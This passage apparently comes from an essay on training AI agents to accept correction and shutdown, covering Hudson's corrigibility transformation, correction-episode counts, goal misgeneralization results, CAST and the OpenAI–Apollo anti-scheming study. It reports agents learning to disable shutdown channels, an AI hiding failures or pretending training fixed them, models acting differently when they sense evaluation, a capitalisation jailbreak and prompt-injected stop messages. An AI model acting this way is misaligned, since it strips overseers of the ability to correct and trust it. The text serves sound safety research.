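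Hudson's own proposal, the corrigibility transformation, converts an existing reward into one that gives the agent no reason to resist correction. It aims to keep the agent fully effective until someone corrects it. It covers any change to the agent's goal that arrives through an approved channel, with shutdown as a special case.

The construction gives the agent an explicit choice, with every action, between accepting and rejecting updates. Rejecting is free, so an agent that wants to keep its goal has no need to pay for sabotage. The developers then train an estimate, Q, of how much reward the agent would earn in the long run under its original goal if it rejected updates. The new reward for action a in situation s is

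Q(s, a, reject) + δ if the agent accepts updates

Q(s, a, reject) if it rejects them

where δ is a small bonus. The agent looks no further than this immediate reward, because Q already includes the long-term consequences.

The next table applies the transformation to the earlier example, with a task worth 1, a 10% chance of a stop, a penalty of 0.02 for blocking and a bonus of 0.05. Under the original goal, a stopped episode earns 0.

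| Choice | Original goal | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the channel alone, reject stops | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Leave the channel alone, accept stops | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Block the channel, reject stops | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Block the channel, accept stops | 0.98 | 1.03 |

With a bonus for choosing to accept stops, the agent's best choice changes from rejecting them to accepting them, and it still has no reason to block the channel. It also has no reason to provoke a stop, because it gets the bonus whether or not one arrives. With an ordinary bonus for complying, the agent gets the bonus only after an interruption, which encourages it to cause one.

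The transformation also addresses the imbalance in training more directly than DReST does. Hudson points out that every action that accepts updates receives reinforcement, including the many taken when nobody intervenes. Episodes without an update also help train the estimate, because accepting and rejecting then lead to the same outcome. In the hypothetical run, all one million episodes could contribute to both the reinforcement and the estimate.

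Hudson proves that an agent that maximises the transformed reward has no incentive to avoid updates and, until an update arrives, performs as well as it would have under the original goal. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't reward preventing updates for its own sake, and that the agent's goal does not otherwise affect how the world responds to its actions. The result also has a gap that matters for software. If the agent can prevent updates without losing reward, the transformed reward doesn't discourage it from doing so. Developers would have to make sure that interfering with the channel reduced the agent's reward.

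Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. The first extends the off-switch test with two tiles that can shut the agent down, one through a proper channel and one through an improper channel, and a button to disable each. The agent should disable only the improper tile. Each agent first trained on 512 examples in which it always rejected shutdown, then on 1,024 episodes of its own. The table gives results from 64 training runs for a version where the improper tile was already off, so the remaining button disabled the proper tile. Crossing the active tile triggered a shutdown signal 90% of the time.

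| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the proper channel | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 92.2% | 0% | 7.8% |
| Standard reward | 7.8% | 0% | 89.1% |
| Small bonus for shutting down (2) | 7.8% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Large bonus for shutting down (128) | 9.4% | 0% | 89.1% |
| Agent unable to reject shutdown | 1.6% | 79.7% | 70.3% |

The last row shows the danger of simply removing an agent's ability to refuse. Most of these agents learned to disable the channel before they crossed the tile. The large bonus had almost no effect, although it was four times the reward for reaching the goal. This is probably because the initial examples had taught the agents to reject shutdown, so they rarely collected the bonus.

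In the second experiment, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking certain supervised unripe fruit could trigger an update that made the agent collect only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, agents with the transformation accepted 97.7% of updates, compared with 5.1% for agents with the standard reward. Agents trained with a large bonus accepted 96.4% there, but the bonus was less effective where fruit was scarcer. These agents also often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for the kind that triggered an update. Agents that could not reject updates learned to avoid supervised fruit and collected about a third less ripe fruit than standard agents.

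Hudson calls these results preliminary and lists tests on language models as a next step. Those tests would need a reliable estimate of long-term reward at each step, which GRPO does not provide. They would also need an agent that can actually reject updates during training. An agent that always accepts would stop producing evidence about what happens when it refuses, so Hudson suggests occasionally carrying out a rejection. With a capable agent, developers would have to do this inside a sandbox, where they could still stop the agent by other means.

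## Adding correction episodes to training

Besides changing how they score interrupted episodes, developers can simply include more of them. How many they need depends on their target.

One possible target is for deference to get as much total reinforcement as the task drive. Suppose, as before, that the hypothetical coding agent passes its tests in 95% of ordinary episodes and obeys half of its stop messages. If x is the share of correction episodes and GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, the two totals are equal when

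x × 0.25 = (1 − x) × 0.0475

which gives an x of about 0.16. The run would need about 20,000 stop prompts instead of 125. With the division, the expected updates in large groups are 0.5 and 0.218, so x rises to about 0.30, or 38,000 prompts. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of obedience, with the agent still passing 95% of its coding tasks.

| Stops obeyed | Without division | With division, large groups | With division, groups of eight |
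|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 69% | 82% |
| 50% | 16% | 30% | 20% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 83% | 69% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 87% | 98% |

An agent that obeys 99% of stop messages requires the same share of correction episodes as one that obeys 1%. The required share is even higher at 99.9%, when extra correction episodes would be least useful. Equal reinforcement matters only if deference and task completion compete in proportion to their total reinforcement. Developers want an agent that stops when told to and otherwise finishes its work, and that goal doesn't imply any particular ratio of updates.

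### Aiming for a rate of obedience

A more sensible target is a rate of obedience, such as 99%. In the model with a single logit, going from 50% to 99% requires

ηn ≈ 108

where n is the number of stop prompts and η is the step size. If η is 1, the 125 prompts already in the run are enough. If η is 0.1, the agent needs about 1,080 prompts, or 0.9% of the run, and if η is 0.01, it needs about 10,800, or 9%. The requirement is a number of prompts rather than a share, so doubling the amount of coding practice would not change it unless that practice interfered with deference.

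Developers would have to find the step size for stop messages by experiment. It may well be larger than for coding, because every stop prompt rewards much the same response, so what the agent learns from one should help with the next. However, raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% takes about eight times as many prompts as raising it from 50% to 99%. Developers would also need to test the agent on about 3,000 stop messages without a single failure to be 95% confident that it disobeys fewer than one in 1,000.

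### How many exceptions changed a game agent's goal

The best evidence on how the share of correction episodes affects what agents learn comes from CoinRun, a video game in which agents trained with the coin at the end of every level learned to run to the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a series of agents and varied the share of training levels that had the coin in a random place. They then tested the agents on levels that all had randomly placed coins, and counted a failure when an agent missed the coin and reached the end.

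Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made failures much rarer, and larger shares reduced them further. One reader of an early version of the results estimated from the graph that 2% had cut the failure rate to about a third. The reader also noticed a possible drawback, as agents died or got stuck more often when more of the coins had been moved.

Agents sometimes hit the coin by accident, so their scores can be misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment without moving any coins in training. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a program that moved and jumped to the right at random. The trained agent ran past coins and then jumped against the far wall. A test of deference needs a similar baseline, because an agent that had already finished its work when the stop message arrived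 would seem to obey.

The exceptions don't have to cover every case. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese placed at random within a region in the top right corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

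*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested much smaller shares in three simpler mazes. The cheese was usually in the corner in one maze and on a dish in another. In the third, the agent had to collect keys to open chests. Training levels usually had few keys and many chests, so an agent could learn to value the keys themselves. The table shows roughly how many exceptions ordinary training needed, and what the same share would mean in the hypothetical run.

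| Game | Share of training levels with an exception | Equivalent number of stop prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 2% (large improvement) | 2,500 |
| Cheese on a dish | 1% | 1,250 |
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | 12,500 |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | 12,500 |

All four shares are below the 16% needed for equal updates, but they are at least 10 times the hypothetical run's 0.1%. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the maze with the dish.

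Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that rare exceptions can fail to correct an agent's goal. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1, that exceptions make up a share α of training levels, and that training stops once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible. Ignoring every exception lowers the agent's average reward by at most α. If α is no larger than ε, an agent with the wrong goal can therefore meet the stopping criterion. That condition could easily hold in the hypothetical run, where α is 0.001. The theorem shows only that the agent can finish training with the wrong goal, not which goal it will learn.

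These results count against a strict reading of premise 3, but less than the 2% figure might suggest. Going after the coin earned a reward in every CoinRun level, including the 98% where running to the end also worked. The other 2% therefore favoured a goal that worked in every level over one that worked in most. In the hypothetical run, the disposition to finish unless told to stop has the same advantage.

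A language model could need a smaller or larger share of correction episodes than these game agents did. The CoinRun agent was a small network trained from scratch on screen pixels over 200 million time steps. It had to learn that coins mattered, whereas a language model can already interpret "stop" and follow instructions, which should reduce the number of examples it needs. But people can ask an agent to stop in many ways, some of them indirect, while a coin is easy to recognise. Obeying a stop message also requires the agent to abandon its work, while a moved coin only changes its route. The game results support the idea that a few per cent can be enough, but they can't be used to set a percentage for language models.

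### Oversampling and then correcting for it

Statisticians have long studied rare events by simulating them more often than they really happen. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Their examples include a failed link in a computer network and a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. In a simulator, they raise the probability of the event from its true value, ε, to a higher value, ε̂. They then multiply each update by a weight, which is

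ε / ε̂ after a rare event

(1 − ε) / (1 − ε̂) after an ordinary one

If stop messages really occur in 0.1% of episodes but appear in 16% of training episodes, each stop episode gets a weight of 0.00625 and each ordinary episode a weight of about 1.19. The weights keep the estimate unbiased, so on average it equals the estimate from the true frequencies, and the extra stop episodes make it less noisy. The algorithm also adjusts ε̂ as it learns, sampling an event more often when it accounts for more of the expected reward.

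Frank and colleagues used the method to estimate how well a fixed policy performs. They assumed that the agent's actions don't affect when the rare event happens, but real overseers stop an agent because of what it is doing. Ciosek and Whiteson (2016) extended the approach to policy gradients. Their method learns which events to oversample to reduce noise in the gradient, and it greatly outperformed existing policy gradient methods in several tasks with significant rare events.

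However, the weights would cancel most of the added prompts' effect on deference. Twenty thousand stop prompts with a weight of 0.00625 push the agent towards stopping only as hard as the original 125. That push would be about 13 times less noisy, which is useful when so few prompts have to outweigh accidental credit. But developers who want a stronger push have to leave out the weights and accept that they are training the agent for a world with more stop messages than the real one.

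That choice affects how the agent interprets unclear messages. Suppose that "let's leave it there for today" is 20 times as likely when the overseer wants the agent to stop as when the overseer doesn't. If overseers want the agent to stop in 0.1% of episodes, the message means "stop" only about 2% of the time, and an agent that maximises its average reward should carry on. If they want it to stop in 16% of episodes, the message means "stop" about 79% of the time, and the agent should stop. Oversampling would make the agent stop more readily when it is unsure.

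Some of this bias is desirable, because an unnecessary halt usually causes only a short delay, while ignoring a stop can cause irreversible damage. Too much would make the agent useless. The ordinary episodes help limit the bias, since an agent that halts without reason fails its tests. Developers can also add harder cases where the agent is rewarded for continuing, such as when a program's output includes "process stopped" or a user asks why an earlier job stopped.

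### Where the episodes could come from

Simulating correction episodes takes fewer resources than getting them any other way. Developers can take any coding prompt, insert a message from the overseer at a random point and have a program check whether the agent changed any files afterwards. Sampling long episodes takes a lot of compute, but developers can save the work done before the message and sample several responses from that point. If the message arrives after 10,000 tokens of work and each response takes 200, eight separate attempts would use 81,600 tokens, while eight responses to the same saved record would use 11,600, including the original work. If the record came from an ordinary episode that developers had already generated, they would need only 1,600 more tokens. This method also limits the update to what the agent did after the message, so the reward for its response doesn't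 wrongly reinforce or discourage the earlier work.

Supervised demonstrations have an advantage over rewards mainly when the agent rarely obeys. In the single-logit model, the two methods need almost the same number of prompts to raise obedience from 50% to 99%. Developers could therefore start with demonstrations and switch to rewards once groups of attempts regularly include some successes. An agent trained only on demonstrations practises on someone else's responses, so it may not learn to recover from its own mistakes, such as running one more command before it notices the message.

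Logs of real corrections contain wording and circumstances that developers might not think to simulate. Developers can cut a log at the moment the user stepped in and have the current agent respond from there. Scoring the response is difficult because developers must work out what the user wanted. Someone who interrupts with "no, the other file" wants the work to continue, so rewarding a complete halt would wrongly train the agent to stop. Logs also contain few of the most important cases, such as shutdown during a dangerous action. Developers may also need users' permission to train on the logs.

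Developers could also search for situations in which the agent fails. In *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, Alexander describes this as the default plan for aligning AI systems and says that some AI companies have proposed versions of it. Developers would correct failures that appeared in use and set traps that might tempt an AI to misbehave. A trusted AI could generate a million strange situations and report the ones in which the tested AI behaved worst, and developers would then train away each failure. To improve deference, they could vary the wording of stop messages, the amount of unfinished work and the reason for stopping, and concentrate training on the combinations in which the agent ignored the message.

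Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested an automated version of this idea in their mazes. Their methods select levels with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every method produced the intended goal when exceptions made up 1% of levels, while ordinary training required about 10%. The most advanced combination also altered existing levels and used the exact best possible score. It produced the intended goal in all three mazes at every nonzero share of exceptions they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

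In the hypothetical run, an agent that obeys half of its stop messages has an average regret of 0.5 on stop prompts and at most 0.05 on coding prompts. The same approach would therefore concentrate training on the stop prompts until obedience reached about 95%, then shift back to the coding prompts. It would not need to estimate the best possible score for a plain stop message, because that score is known in advance. Estimating the best score was a serious problem in the games. In the maze with keys and chests, the advanced method had to do so and performed worse than ordinary training.

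Selection can only choose from episodes that already exist. When no training level contained an exception, methods that only reused or slightly altered the levels usually failed, although one version succeeded because its alterations could create exceptions. Before selection could help with the published training mixtures, someone would have to write stop messages or build a generator that produces them.

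Alexander mainly worries that the AI might not cooperate with the plan. If it already understands its situation and wants to keep its goals, it will try to hide its failures or pretend that training has fixed them. The plan therefore works best on an agent that is already fairly deferential, which is a good reason to add correction episodes early, before extended task training has weakened deference much. Alexander also mentions possible checks on dishonesty, including searching the network's internal activity for signs of lying.

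He also worries about failures that remain in situations nobody can test. They might do no harm until developers use the AI to build its successors, which could inherit the mistakes in a form that is harder to correct.

### Making corrigibility the only target

Each of these methods adds deference to a training run that also teaches the agent to finish tasks. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes training for corrigibility alone. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Such an agent would write code because one of those people had asked for it. Finishing the code would have no value of its own, so a stop message would replace one request with another.

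In an interview with Wilbin, Harms argues against combining corrigibility with another main goal, because a goal such as curing cancer gives an agent reasons to resist anything that might prevent it from succeeding, including correction. Developers would then have to make corrigibility strong enough to overcome those reasons in every situation. *0. CAST*, Harms's overview of the proposal, says that training for corrigibility as one of many desirable properties is "likely a bad idea".

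If the proposal worked, all one million episodes in the hypothetical run would reinforce deference, and the rarity of stop messages would hardly matter. But a reward for passing tests can't selectively reinforce deference, because an agent that wants to help its overseer and an agent that just wants to finish can write the same code and earn the same score. Developers would need to reward behaviour that distinguishes these two agents during ordinary work. An agent of the kind Harms describes would report possible mistakes without being asked, avoid changes that are hard to reverse and check before doing more than was requested. A scorer could look for each of these behaviours in a normal coding episode.

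It is uncertain whether training on many such behaviours would produce a single goal. Harms expects an agent to first memorise particular responses, then develop a loose collection of aims that might never merge into one. Some critics would rather start with a narrow requirement, such as shutting down when someone presses a button, and add others as gaps appear. Harms objects that an agent whose only goal was to remain easy to shut down might resist or deceive its developers when they tried to add other requirements. Potham and Harms propose a research programme but report no experimental results, so there is not yet any evidence that the approach works better than a mixture of targets.

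### Teaching the agent whose instruction counts

An agent that halts whenever it reads "stop" would be easy to sabotage by prompt injection, since an attacker could hide the word in any document the agent reads. More correction episodes could make this worse if all of them rewarded halting, because the agent might learn to respond to the word regardless of who sent it.

Developers can train an agent to take a message's source into account by using pairs of episodes that contain the same message from different sources. Halting earns the reward when the message comes from the overseer, and continuing earns it when the message appears in a document the agent is reading. Because the wording is identical, the agent can score well on both only by telling the sources apart. Harder pairs could involve a colleague with authority over one part of the project, or a message that falsely claims to come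 from the overseer.

In cases that remain unclear, the agent could pause and ask the overseer through a channel that outsiders can't use. An attacker could use this to cause delays, but a delay is usually less dangerous than ignoring a genuine stop message.

### Whether the lesson carries over

Training on particular failures can leave similar ones uncorrected. Alexander recalls that ChatGPT once refused to explain how to make methamphetamine but answered when the question was written in alternating capital and small letters. Similarly, an agent trained to stop during coding tasks might ignore a stop message while negotiating a purchase. To address this, developers can vary the training episodes and reserve some kinds for testing. If they trained on coding and research tasks, for example, they could test the agent on purchases and on shutdown.

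A large experiment on a related behaviour gives some reason for optimism. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles before acting. The principles ruled out covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In 26 evaluations (more than 180 environments) that differed from the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

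The lesson clearly carried over to situations outside training, and teaching a principle with its reasons may generalise better than rewarding isolated cases. But the experiment did not vary the number of training examples, so it provides little evidence about the effect of that number. It also measured covert actions rather than obedience to stop messages, which an agent could ignore openly.

The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation. When the researchers increased this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions, and when they reduced it, the models took more.

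Simulated stop messages carry the same risk. If they always arrive halfway through a task, in the same polite sentence and with no explanation, the agent could learn to obey messages that look like training and still ignore real ones. Developers can make the simulations more realistic by copying the timing and wording of real corrections. They can also train a separate model to tell simulated interruptions from real ones, and revise the simulations until that model does no better than chance. A stronger test would be for staff to send unannounced stop messages during real work and check whether the agent obeys them as often as it obeys simulated ones.
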